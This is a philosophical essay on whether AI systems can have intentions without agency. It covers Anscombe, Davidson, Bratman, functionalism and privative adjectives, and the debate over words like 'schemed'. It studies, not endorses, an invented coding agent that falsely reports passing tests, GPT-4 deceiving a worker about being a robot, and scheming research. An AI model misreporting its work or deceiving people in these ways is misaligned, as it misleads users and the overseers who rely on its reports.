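# Can an AI system without agency have intentions? The conceptual question and the dispute over anthropomorphic language in AI safety

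## What is disputed, and the terms needed to follow it

People who study AI safety might write that a coding agent "said the tests had passed in order to end the task". They often report that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, "tried" or "wanted" something, or that it "schemed", meaning that it covertly pursued goals its developers or users did not intend. Often they add that they mean such words only functionally. Critics reply that an intention must belong to someone, and that a system without agency cannot have one, functionally or otherwise. The dispute is partly about what an intention is, which is a philosophical question, and partly about how to describe machines whose behaviour engineers need to predict and control.

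Suppose a programmer asks AI software to repair a faulty program. The software edits the code and runs the tests, short programs that check whether the code does what it should. Two tests fail. The software then prints "All tests pass", and this report of success closes the session. Anyone who reads the log can agree on these facts. The disagreement starts over whether the software printed the message in order to close the session.

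Someone who adds those words may mean only that the behaviour fits a pattern, in which the software tends to produce whatever message will close the session. This is the pattern reading. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which people describe as "trying" to keep a room at a certain temperature whether or not anything inside it corresponds to trying. The pattern reading is modest, but it can still be wrong. Suppose the programmer changes the rules so that only a report of failure closes the session, and states this in the instructions. If the software still prints "All tests pass" just as often, it was not producing whatever message would close the session, and the sentence is false even on this reading.

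On the functional reading, something inside the software played the causal role that an intention plays in a person. It was in place before the message, led to the message as a means of ending the task, and would have led to some other means if that one had been unavailable. Sen Sharma and colleagues define goals similarly, as states that a system settles on before it acts, that it can realise in different ways in different surroundings, and that last while it carries them out. But the message could have had another cause. Many reports on repaired code end with "All tests pass", and a model that has learned from such reports may simply have finished its own in the usual way. The session would still have closed, but the prospect of closing it would not have helped produce the message.

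On the subject reading, someone or something had the purpose of ending the task. People normally mean this when they say such a thing about a human colleague. He wanted to be done, one could ask him why he lied, and his manager could hold it against him. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to be such a subject. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) recounts John Searle's view that nothing has genuine mental content without consciousness. Other accounts emphasize responsibility. A log of many sessions is direct evidence about the pattern reading. It is evidence about the functional reading only when combined with an argument that rules out other causes, and about the subject reading only when combined with a theory of what subjects are.

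### From predicting text to running a loop

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a language model. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed very large amounts of text to a neural network, a program made of layers of connected nodes in which a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. The network predicts missing pieces of the text, each a word or part of a word. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, and it repeats this process over billions or trillions of examples.

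That procedure is defined without reference to purposes, but the people who wrote the text had purposes, and a program may predict their next word better if it tracks those purposes. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that language models do this. On his account, a model can infer from a stretch of text, and represent, properties of the sort of writer likely to have produced it, including what that writer was trying to communicate. These representations then shape what the model writes next. He called this a specific and narrow sense in which language models are models of intentional communication. Whether a model that represents a writer's intention thereby has an intention is a separate question.

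Further training then shapes the model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on chosen examples of the output they want. In reinforcement learning, they score its outputs, and the algorithm makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. A good score is usually called a "reward", a technical term that does not imply the model enjoys anything. Sometimes people do the scoring, but for mathematics and computer code a program can often do it by checking whether the answer is right. In the invented case, if developers rewarded every session that closed with a report of success, without looking at the tests, training would strengthen whatever produced such reports. That would explain where the habit came from, but not whether it now works through a state that stands for the end of the task.

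A model on its own takes in text and returns text. Engineers turn it into what they call an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software, known as scaffolding, and giving it access to tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. The scaffolding passes the model an instruction. The model returns text that names a command, the scaffolding runs the command and adds the result to the text so far, and the model continues from there. The loop repeats until some condition stops it. "The coding agent" in the example is this whole arrangement, and what it "said" is text the model produced on the last turn.

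When engineers call a system an "agent", it does not follow that the system has agency in the philosophical sense. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, prefer "agentic tool", which they define as a system that can pursue specified goals with some operational autonomy while its objectives remain grounded in human design and use. They mean the term not to imply human-like intentions or moral responsibility. They are also wary of "say", because a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents ChatGPT as a speaker. The invented sentence therefore suggests the subject reading even before the phrase "in order to".

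### Intention and its neighbours

Philosophers use "intentionality" for something much wider than intention. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, offers "aboutness" as the nearest synonym. A belief that it will rain is about the rain, and a fear of dogs is about dogs, though neither is an intention to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* treats intending as one of many states with this property, and says it differs from beliefs, hopes and desires in its distinctive role in bringing about action. In the example, intentionality concerns whether the string "All tests pass" is about the tests for the software that produced it or only for the people who read it, while intention concerns whether the software produced the string to end the task. The two are easy to confuse, especially because critics of safety research sometimes use the wider word. *Lessons from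 a Chimp* (2025), a critique of studies of scheming, interprets talk of a model's beliefs, preferences and goals as the claim that the model has "intentionality".

An intention also differs from a goal that somebody else has specified. A thermostat's setting reflects its owner's goal, and the instruction to repair the code reflects the programmer's. Safety researchers often say that an AI agent "pursues" such a goal, which may mean only that it carries out the instruction. Cases are harder when a system does something nobody asked for. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a test in which OpenAI's model GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites, and asked a freelance worker for help. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The model, which the testers had prompted to write out its reasoning, wrote that it should not reveal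 this, and then gave an answer that concealed it. People had supplied the goal of solving the puzzle, but deceiving the worker was an intermediate step that emerged during the task, although the paper grants that the goal and the context completely determined it. The coding agent's case is similar, except that ending the task with a false report does not serve the programmer's goal of getting working code.

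Ordinary usage adds a complication because "intention" covers several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates an intention for the future (I intend to finish the review by Friday) from the intention with which someone acts (I am typing in order to finish it) and from acting intentionally (I am typing these words on purpose). Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), the book behind much of the modern discussion, introduced the subject under the same three headings. A person can have one of these without another. He may intend to review a book that he has not yet opened. Someone paid to pump water into a house's cistern may also keep pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. On the encyclopedia's account, he poisons the people inside intentionally, though he neither intended nor desired their harm.

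The invented sentence describes the agent as acting with the intention of ending the task. Misleading the programmer might be a known by-product, like the poisoning, or it might have played no part in producing the message. A writer therefore needs separate evidence to go from "in order to end the task" to "in order to deceive", and writers of reports on AI systems can make that step without noticing.

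Intending also differs slightly from wanting. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the example of people who intend to exercise but have no wish to, and adopts an older definition of intention as "choice with commitment". Most philosophers since the 1970s have treated this commitment as a mental state that helps to explain what a person does. Those who follow Anscombe disagree. They hold that to intend something is to be already in the process of doing it, however feebly, and that the action need not have a separate state behind it. The functional reading fits the majority view better, since investigators who adopt it look for a state.

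### What "functional" adds and leaves out

In the philosophy of mind, functionalism is the doctrine that the role a mental state plays, rather than what it is made of, makes it the kind of state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simple account of pain. On that account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In humans, a certain kind of nerve activity may fill that role. Something else might fill it in a Martian or an android, which according to functionalism would then be in pain too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares mental states to mousetraps, since anything that traps or kills mice counts as a mousetrap.

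The word "functional" adds to a description of behaviour a claim about its inner causes and how they work together. Behaviourists tried to do without inner causes, but behaviour can mislead, since a good actor can fake a wince and a determined patient can suppress one. Calling the coding agent's intention functional therefore implies more than a pattern in its messages. It implies, for instance, that some internal state tracked whether the task was over, and that this state worked together with others that registered what a report of success would do.

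Calling a capacity "functional" makes no claim about what the system is made of or whether it has experiences. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of how language models represent the outcomes of their options, states that a system can compute future consequences, in the functional sense, without any subjective experience. It adds that this capacity is not enough for the wider set of goals, beliefs and desires that people associate with intentional agency.

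A researcher who says that a model "functionally" intended something has also not said which functional role defines an intention. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) raises the same problem for beliefs and desires. One functionalist theory defines them by dispositions to behave and think in certain ways, and on that theory AI agents built on language models can have them. Another takes the defining roles from empirical human psychology, and on that theory these agents may well not have them, because their internal workings differ so much from ours.

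The phrase "only functionally" is also ambiguous. For a convinced functionalist, a state that plays the full role of an intention is an intention, so "only" adds nothing. A writer who uses the phrase as a disclaimer must either be declining to make a further claim, perhaps about experience, or doubt that functionalism is right about intentions. Some writers use "functional" more loosely. Freire and colleagues group functional and "as-if" descriptions together, but an as-if description can be useful even when nothing inside the system plays the role of an intention, which makes it equivalent to the pattern reading.

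### The two disputes

One dispute is over whether the functional claim makes sense once its author has denied that the system has agency. The philosopher Donald Davidson held, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy many others agree, that an action is something an agent does that is intentional under some description. Critics who tie intention to agency in this way think that an intention without an agent is a contradiction in terms. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues more directly that language models "clearly cannot have a purpose", since they are algorithms that a mechanical device performs, whereas humans are organic. A functionalist would reject that contrast, because functionalism holds that the material does not matter. Others try to identify the functional role of intention without first deciding what the whole system is. *Meaning without reference in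 large language models* (2022), for example, proposed to treat the question of intent as a question about goal-directed planning, and judged it probable that large models do plan in an implicit way. Much depends on what denying "agency" is meant to rule out. If it rules out the capacity to select means to an end, the functional claim contradicts itself. If it rules out only responsibility or experience, a contradiction is much harder to find.

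The other dispute, which became a public quarrel in 2026, is over whether safety researchers should use these words at all. *Lessons from a Chimp* argues that the researchers' findings often do not justify the words. In one experiment it discusses, researchers told a model to write positive comments on a post about a company's electric-vehicle work, without telling it what the comments were for. The model did not mention the request, and the researchers took this to show that deception can happen "spontaneously". But the vocabulary is also useful. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that one can predict what an assistant such as ChatGPT will write by treating it as a helpful and honest character with matching beliefs and goals, and a researcher who gives up such terms needs another way to state the prediction. This dispute would remain even if the first were settled. Someone could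 hold that the coding agent had a functional intention to end the task and still avoid the word in print, because readers will picture a liar. It is also possible to think the claim literally false and keep the word as the shortest description of what the agent will probably do next time.

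## Is intention without agency like dehydrated water?

Critics who think the functional claim contradicts itself can set out their objection in four steps.

1. An intention is a state of an agent, so nothing but an agent can have one.
2. The AI system is not an agent.
3. Therefore the AI system has no intentions.
4. A writer who accepts that the system is not an agent, and still speaks of "its intention" in a functional sense, has removed what makes something an intention and kept only the word.

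The critics use the comparison with dehydrated water in the last step of their argument. Dehydrating milk leaves a powder, but dehydrating water leaves nothing. On the critics' view, "an intention without an agent" likewise describes nothing that could ever exist. They therefore consider the functional claim worse than a merely false one, such as the claim that the coding agent intends to take a holiday. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Rao makes a related charge against some of the mental terms used in debates about AI. He borrows the phrase "philosophical nonsense" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and warns that sentences with such terms can read smoothly while making no real claim.

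### What a modifier can remove

Linguists classify adjectives by what they imply when attached to a noun. Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, reviewed the usual classification, and Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, restated it before proposing a change. In her notation, ‖N‖ is the set of things to which a noun N applies. "Carnivorous" picks out the overlap of two sets, so ‖carnivorous N‖ = ‖carnivorous‖ ∩ ‖N‖. "Skilful" picks out some members of the noun's own set, so ‖skilful N‖ ⊆ ‖N‖. A skilful surgeon is a surgeon but may be a bad violinist. "Alleged" leaves membership in the noun's set open, so an alleged murderer may or may not be a murderer. "Fake" and "counterfeit", which linguists call privative, pick out only things outside the noun's set, so ‖counterfeit N‖ ∩ ‖N‖ = ∅. Coulson and Fauconnier (1999), in *Fake Guns and Stone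 Lions*, trace this definition to a 1975 paper by Kamp.

Decaffeinated coffee is still coffee. A fake gun, on this classification, is not a gun, but it is still an object. There is no such thing as dehydrated water, so ‖dehydrated water‖ = ∅. The empty set is a subset of every set and overlaps with none, so the phrase trivially satisfies both the rule for "skilful" and the rule for "fake". The adjective makes sense in "dehydrated milk", but "dehydrated water" fails because water is what dehydration removes. "Decaffeinated caffeine" would fail for the same reason.

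The comparison therefore works only if agency is essential to intention. If agency is instead like caffeine in coffee, usually present but removable, then intention without agency is unusual but possible. Someone who draws the comparison has assumed that agency is essential and still needs an argument for it.

The word "functional" modifies "intention" differently from "without agency". To a convinced functionalist, a functional intention is an intention, just as a functional kitchen is a kitchen. A cautious safety researcher may use "functional" more like "alleged", to leave open whether the system has an intention, and a critic may hear it as "fake".

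Partee herself came to doubt that any adjective excludes its noun outright. People ask "Is that gun real or fake?", which would be a pointless question if calling something a gun already implied that it was real. In Polish, an adjective can sometimes be separated from its noun, and she found the pattern more orderly if "fake" and "counterfeit" belong in the same class as "skilful". She proposed that hearers stretch the noun "gun" to cover fake guns too, so that the adjective can distinguish some guns from others. In *Keeping Fake Simple* (2024), Guerrini rejects this and argues that a fake gun is something that is not a gun but is intended to resemble one. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) lists several rival accounts of how these adjectives combine with nouns.

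If Partee is right, a reader who meets "functional intention" can stretch "intention" in the same way, to cover states that guide behaviour in a system without experience. That would explain why most readers do not find the phrase absurd, unlike "dehydrated water". It would not show that such states are intentions, just as stretching "gun" to cover toys does not make a toy able to fire. Performing a thing's function is also not always enough to count as that thing. It is enough for a mousetrap, but *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024), a study of how language models interpret new adjective-noun pairs, reports that a model rated a nineteenth-century fake leg of wood and leather as probably not a leg, although its owner could presumably walk on it. Functionalists think that performing the function is enough for an intention, as it is for a mousetrap, while their opponents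 think that "intention" works more like "leg".

A writer who wants to stay out of this dispute can avoid the noun. *Not a goal, a goal-like behavior* recommends adding the suffix "-like" to show that the output can be interpreted as if the model had a goal. However, this wording gives up the functional claim and keeps only the pattern reading.

### Three accounts of intention

Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, illustrate this with a man who is sketching a robot. He is moving his pencil to draw a robot, and he is drawing a robot to express his enthusiasm for the ways in which humans and AI interact. These answers lead to the intention with which he acts, and he can give them without watching his hand. Anscombe called this practical knowledge. According to a summary that Zhang and Varshney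 take from the philosopher John Schwenkler, someone who acts intentionally knows that he is doing so, and he needs no observation either to know it or to explain why he is doing it.

If the programmer asks the coding agent Anscombe's question, the model will produce an answer, perhaps that it wanted to close the session. But it may be composing that answer from the log of its own messages, as a bystander could, and then the answer rests on observation. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, note that anyone can get such explanations out of a model after the event, and that their relation to its earlier outputs is dubious. So on Anscombe's account a fluent answer is not enough, and one would have to show that it comes from whatever produced the message. Zhang and Varshney go further, holding that an AI system can only simulate giving reasons, because people learn to give reasons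 among other conscious beings. But Schwenkler's criteria mention neither consciousness nor other people, so Zhang and Varshney's claim needs a separate argument.

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Davidson explained intentional action by its cause. He argued that a person acts for a reason when a desire, together with a belief that the action would serve it, causes the action. In his example, a man flips a switch, which turns on the light and also alerts a prowler he doesn't know is there. This is one action with several true descriptions, and it is intentional under "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the prowler". The coding agent likewise printed a string, closed the session and misled the programmer in one action. On Davidson's account, its behaviour was intentional, if at all, only under the descriptions that figure in its reasons.

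The want and the belief must also cause the action in the right way. Davidson later imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His want and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson despaired of saying exactly what the right way is, and functional definitions that build on his account don't say either. An investigator who found a state in the model that stands for the end of the session, and showed that it helped to cause the message, would still have to rule out that it did so in some accidental way, as in the climber's case.

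In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that intentions involve more than wants and beliefs, and treated them as parts of plans. An intention excludes conflicting options, requires the person to find a way to carry it out, and stays in place unless something important changes. A woman may want both to catch the nine o'clock train and to have a late breakfast with a friend, but once she intends to catch the train, she has to turn down the breakfast and find a way to the station. She also does not reconsider every few minutes. We can describe all of this without mentioning consciousness or blame. Bratman worked with the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack on a design for artificial agents that would use plans in this way.

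The three accounts connect intention with agency differently. Anscombe found intention primarily in action. Davidson explained agency in terms of intention. Bratman allowed for creatures that act with a purpose but have no plans, so on his view something can be a simple agent without being able to intend anything. The objection starts from a finished idea of an agent and then treats intentions as things that agents happen to have, which none of the three philosophers did.

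### Four senses of agency

The least demanding sense of agency is goal-directed control. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, break it into seven capacities that a system can have to varying degrees. These are representing its surroundings and its own state, having goals, assigning expected values to the behaviours open to it, selecting among them, planning and monitoring itself, learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened, and doing all this without outside control. The larva of a sponge cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and starts cleaning when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either some claim to being an agent, and contrast both with a grain of sand that a current tosses about.

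According to Zhang and Varshney, people more often define agency as the capacity to act intentionally. The larva probably lacks this capacity, because it does not seem to do anything for a reason.

Self-government requires even more, because a self-governing agent sets its own ends or at least endorses them. Chai and Railton observe that people still specify most of the goals of current AI systems, which are free mainly in how they divide and carry out a task. The coding agent, for example, was free to choose its edits but did not choose the job of repairing code.

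Finally, some philosophers reserve "agent" for a conscious being, or for one who can deserve praise and blame. Adults usually meet both conditions, but a being could meet one without the other, so they need separate rows in the table, which applies the three accounts of intention to each sense of agency. The verdicts in the table follow from those accounts, which the three philosophers did not develop with AI in mind.

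| What "agency" means | A case without it | Anscombe | Davidson | Bratman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed control | A grain of sand in a current | Intention without it is contradictory | Contradictory | Contradictory |
| Capacity to act intentionally | A planner who cannot act | Contradictory, at least for her followers | Coherent for a future intention, contradictory for a purpose in acting | Coherent for a plan, contradictory for a purpose in acting |
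| Self-government | A cat stalking a bird; a reluctant smoker | Coherent for both | Coherent for the smoker only | Coherent for the smoker, doubtful for the cat |
| Moral responsibility | A young child | Coherent | Coherent once the child can talk | Coherent once the child can plan |
| Consciousness | None that all sides accept | Doubtful | Open | Open |

A child drags a chair to the kitchen counter to reach the biscuits, and when his father moves the chair, the child fetches a stool. He plainly intends to get a biscuit, but nobody thinks he is morally responsible in the way an adult thief is. If only responsible agents could have intentions, this child would have none. Timaite and Castelle report a similar objection from John Symons and Syed Abumusab, that accounts of agency modelled on adult human cognition risk leaving out children.

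A woman goes to bed intending to phone her brother at eight, and during the night a stroke leaves her unable to move or speak. When she wakes, before she discovers this, she still intends to phone him. Davidson's essay *Intending* (1978) allows for such cases, with the example of a man who intends to build a squirrel house but never does anything about it. Some of Anscombe's followers think that intending is already a way of acting. They would have to say that the woman has begun to phone her brother, which is strained. However, she may not lack agency entirely, because she can still deliberate, and deliberating may itself be something one does on purpose. The case also shows only that intentions for the future might exist without agency. The claim "it printed the message in order to end the task" is about the intention with which a system acted, and nothing can have that kind of intention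 without acting.

The philosophers disagree more about animals. Anscombe allowed that a cat stalking a bird has an intention, although it cannot express one. Davidson thought that a creature without language has no beliefs, so on his account the cat cannot act for a reason. On Bratman's account, the cat may have a purpose without a plan. But their disagreement is not about self-government. All three accounts would treat a smoker's walk to the shop for cigarettes as intentional, even if he wishes he did not want them and so is hardly governing himself.

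The last row has no agreed case because the child, the cat and the planner are all conscious. Ordinary examples therefore cannot show whether something with no experiences could have an intention. Searle argues that it could not, and his argument needs separate treatment.

### The dilemma for the objection

The objection is valid only if "agent" means the same thing in both premises. If it means a system with goal-directed control, the first premise is very plausible, because a state that could not guide anything towards its object would hardly be an intention. But the second premise is then false of many AI agents. A system that edits a program, reads which tests failed and edits it again has several of Chai and Railton's seven capacities to a higher degree than a vacuum cleaner does. If "agent" means a self-governing or morally responsible being, the second premise is much easier to accept,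 but the smoker and the child are counterexamples to the first.

The critic needs a sense of "agent" that makes both premises true. The capacity to act intentionally looks promising, since it is neither trivial nor limited to responsible adults. But to show that a system lacks this capacity, the critic must first show that it never acts with an intention, which is the argument's conclusion. *Machine Intentions* gives the general form of sceptical arguments about machines: an agent in the full sense must have some property P, no machine can have P, and so no machine can be such an agent. It credits the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker with a particularly strong version, in which P is the ability to form intentions. Anyone defending that version must show independently that machines cannot form intentions. A critic who uses its conclusion, that machines are not agents, to prove that they have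 no intentions is arguing in a circle.

The dilemma does not show that any AI system has an intention. A robot vacuum cleaner has goal-directed control but, on Bratman's account, no plans that would rule out one option and require means to another. The claim that "nothing is missing" may therefore be false of intention, even though it is true of agency in this thin sense.

Even the thin sense is less secure than the dilemma suggests. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine attempts to find goals in a model's behaviour and in its internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, the claim that an AI agent has goal-directed control partly reflects how an observer has chosen to describe it. This gives little help to a critic who denies that the agent has such control, because the critic needs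 the denial to be a plain fact and it would depend on the observer just as much.

Some people who want to assign responsibility bypass the problem. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes without attributing consciousness to the system or granting it personhood. But such a legal convention does not establish whether the premises are true.

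### Must an agent keep itself going?

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) define agency in a way that avoids the circle. They work in the enactive tradition, which explains minds by the way living things maintain themselves, and require three things of an agent. It must produce or at least sustain itself as an individual. Its own conditions for continuing to exist must make some things good for it and others bad. And it must regulate its interactions with its surroundings according to those norms, so that it is the source of what it does.

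Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism makes the parts of the cell, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it keeps this process going, and some other chemicals are bad because they would destroy the membrane. The bacterium moves towards the sugar by itself. A nurse's care for someone in hospital also serves that person's norms, but the person is not the source of the care, and Barandiaran and Almendros describe him as a patient, not an agent.

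ChatGPT, they argue, fails these conditions. People and machines keep it in existence, its standards of success come from a training procedure that others designed, and nothing is at stake for it if it fails. It responds to prompts and does not start anything. They soften this last point for models in a loop with tools, which partly steer themselves by rewriting the text they go on to process. They also distinguish the "operations" of a mechanism, which an observer can interpret as means to an end, from the "actions" of an agent, whose purpose comes from within. In these terms, printing "All tests pass" in order to end the task would be an operation, and the functional attribution would be acceptable as long as nobody mistook it for a claim about a purpose.

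This is a better objection than the comparison with dehydrated water, because it identifies what is missing and why present systems lack it. But it still needs to show that intention depends on self-maintenance. The argument is that failure has to matter to someone. If no outcome is better or worse for a system, the "goal" seems to belong to the people who would be disappointed. But many intentions have nothing to do with survival. A woman who intends to finish a crossword fails if she does not finish it, and her intention sets that standard. Barandiaran and Almendros allow for this by adding a level above the biological one, at which a person is a network of habits that sustains itself through action. Her particular goals rest on interests and plans that preserve her identity. But if a network of habits can do what a metabolism does, living tissue is no longer what matters, and the dispute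 is about which kinds of organisation sustain themselves in the relevant way.

Some of their evidence also fits chatbots better than the systems now in dispute. They take ChatGPT's failure to notice its errors unprompted as a sign that it has no norms of its own. But a coding agent can see its errors in test results and often revises its work without further prompting. They could reply that the tests are also somebody else's standard, which seems the stronger point. They also acknowledge that on a computational theory of the mind it is hard to deny agency to systems like ChatGPT. Someone who already holds such a theory will accept their conditions as a good description of organisms but see no reason to apply them to everything that can intend.

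### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) explains that a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text at each step, and a procedure then selects one. The procedure may always take the most probable piece, draw at random from the few most probable ones, or flatten the probabilities before drawing so that unlikely pieces come up more often. Since the draw can differ from run to run, the same prompt can lead to different answers. Keshet argues that this variation is not a choice between alternatives, because randomness does not make a system the author of what it produces, any more than a die is the author of a six.

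The surrounding argument has four premises. First, moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments. Second, such an agent needs "intrinsic intentionality", meaning states that are about something for the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own. Third, this kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires. Fourth, language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard their actions as their own. Keshet compares them with a thermometer that shows 22°C. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake about the weather, because the reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it.

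Keshet is right that sampling is not choosing, but defenders of functional intentions need not say that it is. If the random draw were switched off, so that the model always continued with the most probable piece of text, the coding agent might still report that all tests had passed, and one could still ask what made that report the most probable. If a state in the model selects means to an end, it does so before the draw. Keshet extends his argument to models that write out several lines of reasoning and pick one, arguing that likelihood, consistency or an external score determines the pick. A functionalist would dispute that this prevents the pick from also being a response to reasons.

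His description of training is also incomplete. He writes that a model learns from text by human authors and that sampling plays no part until the model is in use. That is true of pre-training but not of reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own output. Training on its own output does not give a model commitments, but we cannot determine what a finished model's states do from a description of pre-training alone.

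Keshet replies to functionalists that equivalence "at the level of input–output behavior" does not make a system's states meaningful for it. Functionalists would agree, because two systems with the same outputs can produce them through different inner causes. His conclusion is about moral responsibility, and the child with the biscuits has intentions without being morally responsible for them. An argument that models cannot bear responsibility may therefore not show that they lack intentions.

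The remaining idea is commitment, which Keshet supports partly by citing Bratman. Keshet observes that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. If a model's apparent plans changed as easily, they would not be intentions on Bratman's account either, since intentions must persist and rule out conflicting plans. Researchers could test this by interrupting the coding agent, or offering it an easier task halfway through, and seeing whether whatever guided its earlier steps continues to guide it. A person's intentions for this afternoon need not agree with his opinions of last year, so a plan that lasted only as long as the session might be enough to count as an intention.

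### Is agency a property at all?

Timaite and Castelle would reject both sides of the dilemma because each treats agency as something an individual has. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that people attribute agency to one another and hold one another to account, and that there is no underlying property to find or measure. For example, Samoan grammar can show whether a speaker regards someone as the agent of what happened. They also propose that people who use AI agents ask whether they would blame the system for a failure, whether it could answer for what it did, and whether they would give it a present and expect something in return. If these questions sound absurd, the system is not an agent in their sense.

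Timaite and Castelle conclude that when safety researchers tell a model that it "wants" to achieve something and then look for deception, they have already treated it as something that follows instructions and is accountable for the result. On their view, language models are then agents, but only for those researchers who treat them that way. Timaite and Castelle also see an incentive for companies to call a product an "agent", since this may make it easier to let the blame fall on the product.

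This is persuasive as an account of how people come to be held responsible, but it helps the critic less with intention. Suppose a court refuses to hear a man because he has no legal standing. Nobody in the courtroom treats him as accountable, but he may still have come intending to be heard, since his status does not change what led him there. Likewise, if agency is a matter of standing in a community, the coding agent could lack it entirely while some state in the system selected a false report as a means of ending the session. Timaite and Castelle could answer that calling such a state an "intention" already begins to treat the system as accountable. That is a reason to use the word carefully, but the functional claim could still be made in other words.

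### Agency without intelligence, and agency without an author

Luciano Floridi divides the concepts in almost the opposite way from the critics. Van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* quotes his view that with systems such as ChatGPT, people have separated the ability to act successfully from any need to be intelligent or to understand. He calls these systems "intelligence-free agents". His view rests on a very wide definition he developed with J. W. Sanders, in which an agent is any system that starts a change in its environment or exerts power on it. They accept that a human being does not differ from an earthquake in this respect.

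Under Floridi's definition, AI systems are agents without further argument. But so are earthquakes, which have no intentions, so being an agent in this sense is no evidence of having intentions. Van Lier objects that "agent" then means little more than "cause", and proposes that an agent is something that things can be "up to". She also points out that ChatGPT needs a person to write the prompts and judge the results, so the agent, if there is one, is the person and the program together, and this joint agent does not lack intelligence. Her point, made in 2023, is weaker for an AI agent that takes one instruction and then works through many steps on its own. Her other example, a self-driving laboratory in which software designs experiments and a robot carries them out, is closer to that case. She leaves open whether the laboratory is autonomous or only automated at a higher level.

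In *Goals Without Authors*, LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer designs for AI, distinguishes two kinds of agency by their origin. Explicit agency arises when engineers put a model in a loop and instruct it to continue until the task is done, so its source is obvious. Implicit agency is goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. LawZero traces it to pre-training, in which models learn to imitate people who are pursuing goals, and to reinforcement learning, which rewards the coherent pursuit of goals. LawZero bases this account mainly on how models are built, and grants that studies of such behaviour do not necessarily identify where it came from.

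In these terms, the coding agent's loop is explicit agency, and a tendency to end sessions with false reports would be implicit agency. The distinction matters for one version of the objection. *Machine Intentions* describes this version as the view that a machine has only the intentions its designers confer on it. Nobody gave the system the aim of misreporting the tests. But this alone does not show that the system has a purpose of its own, since the behaviour might be a habit that serves no end.

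## What would make a functional attribution true

The coding agent's false report could have come from a purpose or from a habit. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes the two, and so about what would make it true that the agent printed "All tests pass" in order to end the task.

### Prediction and real patterns

Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its material. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its makers planned, which is how people know, without opening an alarm clock, that it will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expects it to act accordingly. Dennett held that if one can reliably predict a system's behaviour from the intentional stance, the system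 has beliefs and desires, whatever its internal structure.

On this view, the sentence about the coding agent is true if treating the agent as aiming to end the task predicts what it does in a wide range of circumstances, including sessions where a cheerful summary would not close the session but some other message would. It is false if a simpler description, such as "it ends every job with a cheerful summary", predicts just as much.

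Critics usually complain that the stance admits too much, since one can predict a thermostat by supposing that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. Dennett was willing to treat a thermostat as a very simple believer, but he did not accept every such attribution. If we suppose that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can predict that it will stay put, but we could predict that already. With people, descriptions that leave out beliefs and desires miss something. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's exact finger movements as he orders shares by telephone, by calculating the movement of every particle in his body. They would miss that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, for example by writing a letter, and that the market would have reacted in the same way.

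In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett put the point in terms of compression. A pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by a bit map, which records every element separately, even if the description has to include a list of exceptions. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Five cells can form a "glider", a shape that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Saying that a glider is crossing the grid is shorter than listing the state of every cell at every step.

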